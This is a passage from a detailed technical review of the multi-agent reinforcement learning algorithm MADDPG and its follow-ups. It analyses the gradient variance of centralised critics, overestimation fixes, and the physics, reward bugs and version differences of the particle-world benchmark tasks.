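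With the original reward, some sampled gradients do point the wrong way once the agents have left the balanced point. If two agents each choose action 1 with probability 0.6, the true gradient is (0.2, 0.2). A sample points the right way 36% of the time, points the wrong way 16% of the time and is zero otherwise. With $N$ agents, the chances of a right and a wrong sample are $0.6^N$ and $0.4^N$, so useful samples still become exponentially rare as $N$ grows, and the proposition's general conclusion holds. The original reward is also closer to meetup, where the agents can choose any landmark as long as they all choose the same one. Agents there start where the gradient is zero and need random variation to move them towards one landmark.

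Lowe and colleagues present the result as an illustration of the high variance of policy gradients, but they acknowledge that the variance in their example falls as $N$ grows. The gradient falls faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio derived from their formulas, $1/\sqrt{2^N - 1}$, drops from 0.58 for two agents to 0.03 for ten. The result also depends on using the raw reward. Subtracting the average reward of 1/4 in the two-agent game makes the (0, 0) sample informative, because both agents learn that 0 did worse than average. The chance of a step in the right direction then rises from a quarter to a half.

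A centralised critic does not help in this game if it is used in an ordinary policy gradient. The game has one step, so a perfect centralised critic returns exactly the reward for each joint action. The table is therefore unchanged, and the chance that a sampled gradient points the right way is still $0.5^N$. A perfect critic that sees only the agent's own action does better. With two agents, it values action 1 at 0.5, the chance that the partner also plays 1, and action 0 at 0. The sampled gradient then points the right way whenever at least one agent plays 1, which has probability 0.75 for two agents and $1 - 0.5^N$ for $N$ agents. Training such a critic takes data, and the agents must first reach the reward. The appendix says that a centralised critic reduces the variance of the gradient by removing uncertainty about other agents' actions, but in this game the variance is higher than with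 the critic that sees only the agent's own action.

### Equal gradients on average, more noise

Lyu and colleagues proved that this is general. Their starting point is a relation between the two kinds of value. Write $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and bold letters for the whole team's. Then

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\right]$$

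A decentralised critic that has finished learning gives the average of what the centralised critic would say, taken over everything the agent cannot see. The actor's update multiplies the value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on the agent's own history and action. Averaging over the teammates before or after that multiplication gives the same answer, so the expected gradients are equal (Theorem 1). The noise is not equal (Theorem 2). The centralised version has extra variance in proportion to

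$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{Var}\left(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right)\,\lVert\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

which is never negative.

The Climb Game, a classic two-player matrix game, illustrates the first theorem. Each agent has three actions. The best pair, $(u_1, u_1)$, gives a reward of 11, but playing $u_1$ while the partner plays $u_2$ gives −30. Against a partner who picks at random, agent 1's three actions have average rewards of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so the agent drifts towards the safe $u_3$. A centralised critic's table includes the 11, which could be used to identify the best pair. But the actor's update averages that 11 with the rewards for the partner's other actions, including the −30, and gets the same −6.3. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, with 50 runs per method, agents trained with either kind of critic ended at $(u_3, u_3)$, which gives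 a reward of 5. A single controller for both agents always found $(u_1, u_1)$.

The theorems assume that the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, that every agent's policy is stochastic and has the same parameterisation, and that histories have a fixed finite length with a steady distribution. In the longer journal version, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) replace the steady distribution with a discounted count of visits. They still assume accurate critics, though they call this unrealistic. In practice, a decentralised critic is harder to learn because its targets depend on teammates it cannot observe. The choice is therefore between a decentralised critic, which tends to be more biased, and a centralised one, which makes actor updates noisier.

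In the 2021 experiments, with 20 runs per method and settings tuned by grid search, centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally well on most tasks, including the particle world's predator-prey. Where they differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. Some of its runs performed poorly on Cross and Antipodal, two navigation tasks in which agents need to avoid each other for only a few steps. In Dec-Tiger, two agents should listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors together, but agents trained with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door immediately.

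MADDPG breaks several of these assumptions. Its actors have no $\log \pi$ in their update, only the slope of $Q_i$ in their own action, and its data are old. Part of the reasoning carries over all the same. If the teammates' actions $a_{-i}$ do not depend on $a_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[\,\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})\,\right] = \nabla_{a_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[\,Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})\,\right]$$

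The actor still receives only an average over its teammates, however much the critic can distinguish, so there is no more reason to expect MADDPG to escape the Climb Game's trap than an on-policy method. The equality with a decentralised critic does not carry over, because an independent DDPG critic trained on the same buffer would learn a blend of how teammates behaved at different times, not the average over their current behaviour. This is the error from the stationarity example, and an on-policy method avoids most of it because it has no old data. The variance theorem is also weaker here. Teammates' actions add no noise if teammates are deterministic and every agent sees the whole situation, but in MADDPG they add some because the stored actions come from noisy policies and many stages of training.

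The journal version adds another drawback: a critic that uses only the current state, and not what the agents have seen so far, can give a biased gradient when memory matters. In the Dec-Tiger example, with a fixed policy that listens twice and then opens a door, the state-based value of listening is −18.2 wherever the tiger is. After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the correct value is 19.9. Lyu and colleagues class MADDPG's critic as state-based, but they judge that the bias does not arise in its particle tasks, because those are almost fully observable and agents can do well using only the latest observation. This is reassuring about the 2017 results, but it also means that the particle tasks cannot reveal the bias.

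### Stored teammates in the actor's update

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) raises two objections to MADDPG's actor update. First, the update improves each agent's action while holding the others' fixed, so the team can stop at a point where no agent gains by changing alone. Second, it takes the teammates' actions from the replay buffer, and these may differ greatly from what those teammates would do now. The paper warns that this can lead to relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent settles on an action that does tolerably with many possible partners and gives up a better one that needs the right partner. The FACMAC method updates all the actors together and takes every agent's action from its current policy. Its factored critic builds the team's value from one term per agent, as QMIX does.

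A smooth ridge shows how stored actions can hold agents back. Let two agents choose numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let a perfectly accurate critic be

$$Q(a_1, a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2) - 10\,(a_1 - a_2)^2$$

Both agents gain when their actions increase together and lose when their actions drift apart. Suppose both actions are now 0.3. Agent 1's slope is $0.5 - 20(a_1 - a_2)$. If the update uses agent 2's current action, the slope is 0.5 and agent 1 moves up. If it uses a stored transition in which agent 2's action was 0, the slope is −5.5 and agent 1 moves back down. Averaged over the buffer, agent 1 settles only 0.025 above agent 2's average stored action, so the pair can move up no faster than the buffer replaces its contents.

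The experiment in *FACMAC* uses a similar game with a much narrower ridge. Reward rises along a thin path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else a small penalty grows with distance from the origin. Peng and colleagues ran standard MADDPG and a version with their gradient. The standard version got stuck in a local optimum within 200,000 time steps, while the modified one reliably reached the best point. Because the two differ only in the actor's update, the experiment isolates the cause of the difference better than most comparisons between named algorithms.

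The altered update is meant to answer both objections at once, but the one about holding the other agents' actions fixed is doubtful as an explanation of the result. By the chain rule, the joint gradient of Peng and colleagues consists of the same slopes, one per agent, taken at the current actions:

$$\nabla_\theta Q(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \nabla_\theta \mu_1\, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_1} + \nabla_\theta \mu_2\, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_2}$$

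If each agent's gradient is zero at some point, the joint gradient there is also zero. The paper's diagram shows a zero per-agent gradient at the origin but a joint gradient pointing up the path, which cannot both be true of a differentiable critic at the same pair of actions. This makes fresh actions from the other actors the likelier explanation. The fix is therefore simple, since it only requires calling those actors during the update and leaves the critic unchanged.

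The repair had mixed results on larger tasks. Peng and colleagues tried it on two maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. It improved MADDPG significantly on the map with 2 agents and 64 enemies. On the other, harder map, MADDPG learned nothing useful with or without the repair. The repair made no difference for a simulated swimming robot divided between two agents, but with ten agents it clearly helped FACMAC, whose critic is factored.

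A critic that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them, as MADDPG's did in a variant of predator-prey with three predators. The team got 10 if one predator caught the prey with another close by, and −1 if it caught the prey alone. MADDPG's critic can represent such a reward, whereas the standard FACMAC critic, like QMIX's, is restricted in the values it can represent. MADDPG and standard FACMAC both failed to learn anything useful, but FACMAC succeeded when its critic was unrestricted.

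### Overestimated values

MADDPG inherits another weakness from DDPG, a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. A critic always rates some actions too high and others too low, and the actor moves towards highly rated actions, so it tends to choose overestimated ones. The critic's training target includes its estimate for the target actor's next action, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

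In *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019) measured how much MADDPG's critic overestimates reward on Spread, with episodes lengthened to 200 steps. They ran 200 rollouts of 100 steps from recent states and actions in the replay buffer, then compared the discounted reward with the critic's estimate. On average over five runs, the critic overestimated, most of all early in training. Not every run showed overestimation, but those that did ended with significantly worse performance.

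Their remedy is MATD3, which carries over to several agents the changes that an algorithm called TD3 makes to DDPG. Each agent gets two centralised critics, and both learn from the lower of the two target estimates:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q'_{i,j}(\mathbf{x}', a_1' + \epsilon, \dots, a_N' + \epsilon)$$

If the two target critics value the next joint action at −18 and −21, the target uses −21. Using the lower value tends to make the target too low, and MATD3 did underestimate in the same test. Ackermann and colleagues prefer that error because the actor avoids actions with low estimated values, so an underestimate seldom gets into later targets. The $\epsilon$ adds a little clipped noise to stop the critic from forming sharp peaks. MATD3 also updates the actors and target networks only once for every two critic updates.

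They compared the two methods on six particle tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Spread | Similar final reward; MATD3 learned faster |
| Speaker-Listener | MATD3 significantly better |
| Keep-away | MATD3 better in direct play |
| Physical deception | MATD3 better in direct play |
| Predator-prey | MATD3 better in direct play |
| Covert communication | MADDPG significantly better |

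In covert communication, two agents must exchange a message that an eavesdropper cannot decode, and the side that changes its policy faster has the advantage. Ackermann and colleagues attribute MATD3's weaker result on this task to its delayed actor updates. When they varied the delay, less frequent updates helped on every other task but hurt the communicating team on this one. The added noise did not significantly improve results on Spread.

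Ackermann and colleagues chose MATD3's settings by searching 18 combinations and left MADDPG at its published settings, which Lowe and colleagues had chosen for the same tasks. The search gave MATD3 little advantage in learning rate or batch size, because it settled on 0.01 and 1,000, almost exactly what MADDPG already used. The remaining difference in settings was the update delay, which by itself raised final performance on most tasks, so the double critics cannot account for the whole gain. A fairer test of the double critics would compare MATD3 with a version of MADDPG that uses the same delay.

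DDPG overestimates values even with one agent, so the problem does not really come from centralisation. Ackermann and colleagues also found no significant difference in relative overestimation across different numbers of agents. The remedy, a second critic for each agent, does require more networks in a team. Three agents need six critics, again without counting target copies.

### More agents

The drawback of centralisation is that it enlarges the critic's input. Each of the $n$ agents has its own critic, and each critic's input grows with $n$, so the total computation in their first layers grows with $n^2$, or faster where observations also lengthen, as in Spread. A larger input may also be harder to learn from. In the 2017 results, MADDPG's lead over DDPG on Spread shrank from 4.9% to 0.1% in average distance and from 44% to 14% in collisions when the team grew from three agents to six.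 These figures come from three seeds, so the trend is only suggestive. On predator-prey with six and nine predators, Peng and colleagues found that MADDPG agents mostly chased each other, while FACMAC agents learned to chase the prey. FACMAC's critic and gradient both differ from MADDPG's, so the result cannot be attributed to input size alone.

Lowe and colleagues suggested a critic that considers only nearby agents but left it for future work. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, built one and called it MADDPG-K. After each step, the program finds every agent's $K$ nearest teammates and stores their identities with the transition. During training, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observation and action and those of its $K$ neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest. The number of distance calculations still grows with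 $n^2$, but each takes only a few additions and multiplications, far less computation than passing a long input through a network.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder tested MADDPG-K on Spread with three to nine agents and $K = 2$, averaging ten runs. With three agents, each agent's two neighbours are the rest of the team, and the results were nearly identical to MADDPG's. With larger teams, MADDPG-K learned faster and reached higher rewards. Its lead was greatest with five agents and shrank after that. They think that the critic gains from concentrating on nearby agents, and that standard MADDPG would eventually overtake MADDPG-K as the information its critic lacks began to matter.

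Spread is a poor test of that explanation, because most of the critic's input there is redundant. Leaving out a distant agent hides only its velocity and its action. The input is also not constant in size, contrary to the paper's analysis, because each observation still gets longer as the team grows. With the observation and action sizes of OpenAI's version of the task, the numbers are:

| Agents in Spread | MADDPG critic inputs | MADDPG-K critic inputs, $K = 2$ |
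|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | 69 |
| 5 | 175 | 105 |
| 7 | 329 | 141 |
| 9 | 531 | 177 |

The gain may thus come from dropping redundant inputs rather than from attending to the right neighbours. A run using two randomly chosen teammates instead of the nearest two would distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not include one.

MADDPG-K helped less on the other two tasks. Jensen and Goppelsroeder found no significant difference on Simple Adversary, the physical deception task, again with three to nine agents, though MADDPG-K perhaps converged a little faster. On Simple Tag, a predator-prey task, it did not beat their own implementation of MADDPG. That implementation reached higher total rewards than the released OpenAI code, which they attribute mainly to taking random actions before the first update and possibly to using a replay buffer a tenth of the size. They note that total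 reward is a weak measure in a game with opponents, but these two small changes may have mattered more on Simple Tag than the new critic did.

The claim about scale rests on an informal timing test on Spread, in which MADDPG-K needed less time per 100 episodes and the gap widened beyond 45 agents. The reward comparisons stop at nine agents, so for larger teams the study shows only that MADDPG-K runs faster, not whether its agents still learn to cover the landmarks.

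## The particle world: physics, tasks and rewards

The tasks released with MADDPG take place in a flat world of moving discs that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel built to study whether agents who need each other's help would invent a language. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), their agents all followed one policy and relied on a differentiable model of the physics to learn. Lowe and colleagues kept the world, dropped the assumptions of a shared policy and differentiable physics, and added tasks with opponents. The original interest in language explains why several tasks involve messages, and perhaps also why observations in Spread include space for messages even though no agent in that task can send them.

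### Physics

At the start of an episode, the program puts agents and landmarks at random points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Everything starts at rest. A time step lasts 0.1 units, and in OpenAI's code each step updates an agent's velocity $v$ and then its position $p$:

$$v \leftarrow 0.75\,v + 0.1\,\frac{F}{m}, \qquad p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,v$$

$F$ is the total force on the agent and $m$ is its mass, which is 1 for every agent. The factor 0.75 represents damping, which removes a quarter of an agent's velocity at every step.

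In most tasks a full push has a force of 5, which adds 0.5 to the velocity per step, and an agent that keeps pushing approaches a speed of 2. From rest it covers 0.05 in the first step, 0.54 in five steps and 1.06 in eight. Two random points in the square are about 1.04 apart on average, so a typical trip takes about eight steps, or a third of a 25-step episode. The agent also has to plan its stops, because it drifts another 0.6 if it stops pushing at top speed.

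Contact is soft, so two solid discs can overlap, and each then pushes the other away with a force of about 100 times the depth of the overlap. Agents in Spread have a radius of 0.15, so they touch when their centres are less than 0.3 apart. If two of them push straight at each other with full force, they come to rest 0.25 apart, where the overlap of 0.05 produces a force of 5. Fast agents can pass through each other, because the distance between two agents that meet head-on near top speed shrinks by almost 0.4 in one step.

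The code can add random noise to movement and messages, but none of the released tasks turns this on. The program randomly sets starting conditions, such as positions and targets, at the start of each episode. After that, all randomness comes from the agents.

The environment has no walls and sets no time limit. The usual 25-step limit comes from the training script. OpenAI's repository contains two registrations with a 100-step limit, but they refer to a module missing from the repository.

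An agent that can speak outputs a message with one number per available symbol, plus five movement values if it can also move. Other agents receive the message in their next observation. Every message is zero at the first step of an episode, so a listener makes its first move without instructions.

### Spread

Spread has three agents and three landmarks by default. The agents must cover all the landmarks without touching each other, and no agent is assigned a particular landmark. Each agent's 18-number observation includes the positions of everything in the world, as described in the section on MADDPG's inputs.

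Let $D$ be the sum, over all landmarks, of the distance to the nearest agent:

$$D = \sum_{l} \min_k \lVert p_k - q_l \rVert$$

where $p_k$ is the position of agent $k$ and $q_l$ that of landmark $l$. An agent's own reward is $-D$, minus 1 for every agent it is touching. Landmarks are not solid, so an agent can sit right on top of one.

Suppose the three landmarks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 from their nearest agents, and no agents are touching. Then $D = 0.8$, and each agent's own reward should be −0.8. Under OpenAI's collaborative setting, every agent receives the sum of all three rewards, −2.4.

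The sum makes the reward's scale depend heavily on team size. With six agents and six landmarks at the same average distance, $D$ doubles and the program adds it up six times instead of three, so the distance part is four times as large. A contact between two agents subtracts 1 from each agent's reward, and therefore 2 from the shared reward. With three agents, adding 0.67 to $D$ would lower the shared reward by the same amount.

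Two features of the formula affect learning. Only the agent nearest to a landmark affects that landmark's term, so an agent that isn't the nearest to any landmark can move a little without changing $D$. The penalty applies at every step when two agents overlap, so one long collision can reduce the reward more than several brief ones.

A perfect score is also impossible in some episodes. By a geometric calculation, at least two of the three random landmarks are less than 0.3 apart about 18% of the time, and two agents cannot then stand on both centres without touching. The best they can do is stand slightly to either side, which adds at most 0.3 to $D$ and lowers the team's reward by at most 0.9 per step, compared with 2 for a contact.

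### Agents that collide with themselves

The task description implies −2.4, but the original code returns a different value. To count an agent's contacts, it checks every agent, including the agent itself, for a distance between centres less than the sum of the two radii. An agent's distance from itself is 0, which is less than 0.3, so the code counts a contact and subtracts 1 from the agent's reward.

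Every agent therefore pays a penalty of 1 at every step, whatever it does. In the example, each agent's own reward is −1.8 and the shared reward is −5.4. For $N$ agents with $C$ touching pairs, the shared reward is

$$R = -N D - 2C - N$$

With three agents, the last term adds −3 per step, or −75 over a 25-step episode. With six agents, it adds −150 over the same number of steps. In the 200-step episodes that Ackermann and colleagues used to test MATD3, it would add −600 with three agents.

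This is almost certainly a bug, since Lowe and colleagues describe a penalty for agents colliding with each other. All episodes have the same length, so the constant cannot change which behaviour is best, but a critic still has to learn it. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and with no terminal states, −3 per step adds −60 to every value, while a new network's estimates usually start near zero.

The constant distorts percentage comparisons. If one method's return is −150 and another's is −135, the second looks 10% better. Without the −75 that both receive regardless, the returns are −75 and −60, and the improvement is 20%.

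### Speaker-Listener and Reference

In Speaker-Listener, the speaker knows the destination and the listener has to go there. The speaker cannot move. It observes the target landmark's colour as three numbers and sends one of three symbols as a message. The listener can move but not speak. It observes 11 numbers, which give its own velocity, the relative positions of three landmarks and the latest message.

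Each agent's individual reward is minus the squared distance between the listener and the target. When the listener is 0.5 away, both individual rewards are −0.25 and the shared reward is −0.5. Because the distance is squared, the penalty at a distance of 1.0 is 100 times the penalty at 0.1.

In the released code, the listener cannot see the landmarks' colours, although Lowe and colleagues write that it can. None of the 11 numbers in its observation describes a colour. The listener does not need the colours, because the landmarks always appear in the same order, with the red one first. The agents need only agree which symbol stands for which position. A deterministic speaker can assign the three symbols to the three colours in 27 ways, 6 of which give each colour its own symbol.

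The reward also explains a typical failure. If the messages carry no information, the listener minimises its expected squared distance by going to the average position of the three landmarks. Lowe and colleagues observed this with DDPG, whose speaker kept repeating the same symbol while the listener moved to the middle. A listener that stays there loses about 0.44 in reward per step on average, before the doubling.

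In Reference, each agent is both speaker and listener. Each has a target landmark that only its partner knows, and the two targets may be the same. An agent observes its own velocity, the three landmarks, its partner's target colour and its partner's message, which now has ten possible symbols. It moves and speaks at the same time, so with discrete choices it has $5 \times 10 = 50$ actions.

In the Reference task, each agent's individual reward depends only on how far its partner is from the partner's target. The two rewards are then summed, so both agents receive minus the sum of the two squared distances. Neither agent can see where the other is, so an agent cannot tell from its own observations whether its messages worked. The two agents' observations together contain that information, and MADDPG's critic takes both as input. Reference was not among the six tasks in the 2017 paper, though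 it comes in the same repository.

| Task and agent | Observes | Controls | Own reward, before summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, each of three agents | 18 numbers: own motion, landmarks, teammates, empty message slots | Movement | $-D$, minus 1 per contact, minus 1 for itself |
| Speaker-Listener, speaker | 3 numbers: the target's colour | Message, 3 symbols | Minus the listener's squared distance to the target |
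| Speaker-Listener, listener | 11 numbers: own velocity, landmarks, message | Movement | The same |
| Reference, each of two agents | 21 numbers: own velocity, landmarks, partner's target colour, partner's message | Movement and message, 10 symbols | Minus the partner's squared distance to its target |

### Tasks with opponents

The other four tasks in the 2017 paper set agents against each other.

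- In predator-prey, three predators with a top speed of 1.0 chase a prey with a top speed of 1.3 around two large obstacles. Every predator gets 10 for each predator touching the prey, and the prey loses the same amount. The prey also pays for leaving the square, as it could otherwise run away for ever.
- In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and an adversary does not. The agents' reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the distance of whichever agent is nearer to it, so they do well to cover both landmarks and give nothing away.
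- In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary, which doesn't know the target, gains by pushing it away and getting close itself.
- In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message that Eve can also read. Alice and Bob share a random key, and they gain from Eve's errors and lose from Bob's.

The repository also has a single-agent task for debugging and a larger chase with food, forests to hide in and a lead predator that can send messages to the other predators.

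A return in one of these games is hard to interpret on its own. Predators may score 50 because they hunt well or because the prey runs badly, and if both sides improve together, the score may not change. Researchers who want a cooperative benchmark therefore often fix the policy of one side and train only the other. OpenAI's code supports this. If a user attaches a script to an agent, the script chooses the agent's actions and the environment leaves that agent out of the list of learners. Predator-prey is the easiest game to convert because all predators already receive the same reward. Peng and colleagues used a prey that follows a hand-written rule to flee the nearest predator, while Papoudakis and colleagues used opponents they had trained beforehand.

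The fixed opponent then becomes part of the benchmark. Chasing a hand-written prey is a different task from chasing a trained one, and a team may score well by exploiting patterns in one opponent's behavior.

### The versions in use

OpenAI has archived its repository. The code includes a warning to switch to PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, unless researchers want to compare with results from the old code. That advice is out of date because the Farama Foundation, which maintains PettingZoo, removed the particle tasks in version 1.26.0 on 26 April 2026, according to the library's *Release Notes*. Importing the tasks from PettingZoo now raises an error that directs users to a separate package, MPE2.

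MPE2 is the version being maintained in 2026. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* list version 1.0.0 in April, 1.1.0 in May and 1.1.1 on 11 September. Switching an existing program to MPE2 usually requires changing only the import line, according to the Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)*.

PettingZoo's Spread differs from OpenAI's mainly in its reward. In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the source code of the PettingZoo task, agent $i$ receives

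$$r_i = -(1 - \lambda)\,D - \lambda\, c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the number of other agents it is touching. The weight $\lambda$, called `local_ratio`, is 0.5 by default. The count of contacts excludes the agent itself, so the constant is gone. The program also doesn't add the rewards together, so each agent pays only for its own contacts and the agents no longer have identical rewards. A separate critic for each agent, which is redundant in the original Spread, then has something of its own to learn.

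At the default weight, the trade-off for the whole team is the same as before. The PettingZoo rewards of $N$ agents add up to $-\tfrac{1}{2}ND - C$, half of OpenAI's shared reward without the constant. Other weights change the task. Huawei (2023) sets $\lambda$ to 0 in the Spread wrapper for its MindSpore software, so agents there get no penalty for bumping into each other.

| | OpenAI's original | PettingZoo before removal | MPE2 |
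|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's reward in Spread | Sum of all agents' own rewards | Half distance term, half own contacts | Half distance term, half own contacts |
| Penalty for touching another agent | 1, before summing | 1, before weighting | 1, before weighting |
| Penalty for touching itself | 1 per step, before summing | None | None described |
| Episode length | Left to the training script | 25 steps | 25 steps, with optional early ending |
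| Default action | Five numbers, graded values accepted | One of five moves | One of five moves |

OpenAI describes the actions in its original particle environment as discrete. The Farama Foundation, in its introduction to MPE2, describes them as continuous, which is how MADDPG's released trainer treats them. A researcher who runs that trainer on MPE2 has to either switch on the continuous-action option or change how the trainer picks actions. The Farama Foundation also attributes the 25-step default to OpenAI's source code, but that default is set in the training script, not the environment.

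Smaller changes affect movement. PettingZoo 1.23.0, released in May 2023, updates positions before velocities, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's code, so an agent starting from rest reaches every point on its path one step later. The same release also changed the Spread reward, possibly by removing the self-collision, though the notes give no details. Version 1.24.3 corrected the direction of continuous actions, which had been opposite to that of discrete ones. OpenAI's code has the same mismatch. The second of its five moves pushes left when the action is a whole number and right when it is a vector. This does not affect an agent that learns from scratch, but a trained policy will go the wrong way if someone switches it to the other format.

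JaxMARL, a library that runs many environments in parallel on a graphics processor, has its own rewrite of the particle tasks. Its version of Spread uses PettingZoo's defaults of equal weights, 25 steps and discrete moves. OpenRL, another reinforcement learning library, includes a copy that keeps OpenAI's collaborative setting and sets the episode length to 25 steps.

Some versions change what the agents can see. In four of the tasks, Lukas Schäfer's fork of OpenAI's code replaces an agent's observations of anything more than 0.5 away with zeros. Other variants in the fork add random noise to the observations. MPE2 can limit an agent's view to a set number of the nearest agents or landmarks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* page for MPE2, users can also drop the contact penalty in a first stage of training, or end an episode once every landmark has an agent within 0.1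 of it. Ending early changes what a return means. The remaining steps would usually have had negative rewards, so a team that covers the landmarks sooner gets a higher return simply because its episode is shorter.

### One behaviour, six scores

Suppose the agents in the earlier example hold their positions for a whole 25-step episode, with nearest distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and no contacts. Their behaviour is the same in every row of this table.

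| How the return is calculated | One step | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, all three agents added up | −16.2 | −405 |
| OpenAI's original, one agent | −5.4 | −135 |
| OpenAI's original without self-collisions, one agent | −2.4 | −60 |
| PettingZoo or MPE2, all three agents added up | −1.2 | −30 |
| Huawei's weighting, one agent | −0.8 | −20 |
| PettingZoo or MPE2, one agent | −0.4 | −10 |

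The first row is realistic. OpenAI's training script adds up the agents' rewards when it logs an episode, although each agent's reward is already a sum over the team, so the log counts everything three times. A reader who compared a new method's −10 from MPE2 with a MADDPG score of −405 from an older paper would wrongly conclude that the new method was much better.

Readers can convert between some of these numbers if they know the version, the weight, the episode length and whether the figure covers one agent or the team. For three agents and 25 steps, doubling the summed PettingZoo return and subtracting 75 gives the original return for one agent, so −30 becomes $2 \times (-30) - 75 = -135$. The conversion is exact only if the agents move identically in both versions, which they will not do under the same policy if the versions update positions in a different order.

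Physical measurements such as distances and contacts avoid the problem of weights. MPE2 1.0.0 made them available during ordinary runs because, in the Farama Foundation's view, rewards in these tasks do not show how effective a policy is. Contact counts also need care, because the diagnostic functions in OpenAI's code, PettingZoo's Spread and OpenRL's *simple spread* count an agent as touching itself, although PettingZoo's reward no longer does. Summed over three agents and 25 steps, these functions report 75 collisions for a team whose agents never touch, and they count every real contact twice.

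## What success on the particle tasks shows

Lowe and colleagues reported their 2017 results mostly in physical terms, such as how often an agent reached its target, so differences between reward formulas do not affect those measures. They trained each method until it converged, then averaged over 1,000 further iterations. They used 10 random seeds each for Speaker-Listener, physical deception and covert communication, and 3 for each of the other tasks. The tables give averages without standard deviations or confidence intervals.

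### Tasks that separate the methods

Lowe and colleagues used Speaker-Listener to compare MADDPG with five methods that train each agent independently. These include DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

| Method | Average distance from the target | Episodes in which the listener reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
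| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

A listener that ignores the speaker and always goes to the first landmark is right a third of the time, so DDPG's 32.0% success rate is no evidence of communication. The bottom three methods did worse than a listener that never moves, which would be 1.04 from the target on average in the released version of the task, or 1.33 if the table's distances are squared. The world has no walls, so a badly trained listener can keep drifting away.

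MADDPG's 84.0% could be the average of ten similar runs, or of nine runs at 90% and one at 30%. Lowe and colleagues mention that some well-trained listeners hover just outside the target, which fits the first possibility, but we can't tell from the average which is correct. In either case, the lead over DDPG is too large to be luck. If nine out of ten MADDPG runs had learned the task and no DDPG run had, that split would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

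Ordinary policy gradient methods succeeded on two easier versions of the task. In one, the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step. In the other, agents and landmarks started from fixed, evenly spread positions. Agreeing on a code is therefore easy by itself. The independent methods failed when the listener had to learn the code and general navigation together, because the speaker is penalized for sending the correct symbol if the listener moves the wrong way.

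For the tasks with opponents, the fairest comparison keeps the opponent fixed and changes only the team, so the table rearranges the 2017 results that way. For physical deception and covert communication, the score is the team's success rate minus the opponent's, in percentage points. For predator-prey, it is how many times the predators touch the prey per episode.

| Task | Opponent trained with | MADDPG team | DDPG team |
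|---|---|---|---|
| Physical deception, 2 agents | MADDPG | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| | DDPG | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Physical deception, 4 agents | MADDPG | 53.2 | 3.6 |
| | DDPG | 49.4 | −17.4 |
| Covert communication | MADDPG | 44.4 | 1.0 |
| | DDPG | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| Predator-prey, prey 30% faster | MADDPG | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| | DDPG | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Predator-prey, prey 100% faster | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.298 |
| | DDPG | 0.405 | 0.321 |

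MADDPG teams won by a wide margin at deception and covert communication, whichever opponent they faced. The predator-prey results are much less clear. Lowe and colleagues call MADDPG predators far more successful because they made 16.1 touches against the DDPG predators' 10.3, but the MADDPG predators were chasing DDPG prey and the DDPG predators were chasing MADDPG prey. When both chased MADDPG prey, the MADDPG predators scored 11.0 and the DDPG predators 10.3, and the DDPG predators did better when that prey was twice as fast. With three seeds, these results do not show which method trains better predators against competent prey.

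### Spread in the 2017 results

Of the cooperative tasks, Spread is the closest to a standard test in later papers, but the two methods performed almost equally well on it. Both used networks with 128 units per layer.

| | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, 3 agents | 1.767 | 1.858 |
| Average distance, 6 agents | 3.345 | 3.350 |
| Collisions per episode, 3 agents | 0.209 | 0.375 |
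| Collisions per episode, 6 agents | 1.366 | 1.585 |

The distances are close. The relative gap in collisions is larger, but both methods had few with three agents, about one every five episodes for MADDPG and one every three for DDPG. (The paper's text gives this result for two agents, but the table lists three.) Three seeds without error bars are not enough to establish differences of this size.

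The distances themselves are also strange. The caption describes them as the average distance of an agent from a landmark, but the diagnostic function in OpenAI's released code adds up the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent. By a geometric calculation, that sum is about 1.9 for three agents placed at random in the square used by the released code, and about 2.7 for six. If the table reports the sum, MADDPG beat random placement by less than 10% with three agents, and both methods did worse than random with six. If the table reports an average per landmark, MADDPG's 1.767 with three agents is well above 1.04, the average distance between two random points in the square.

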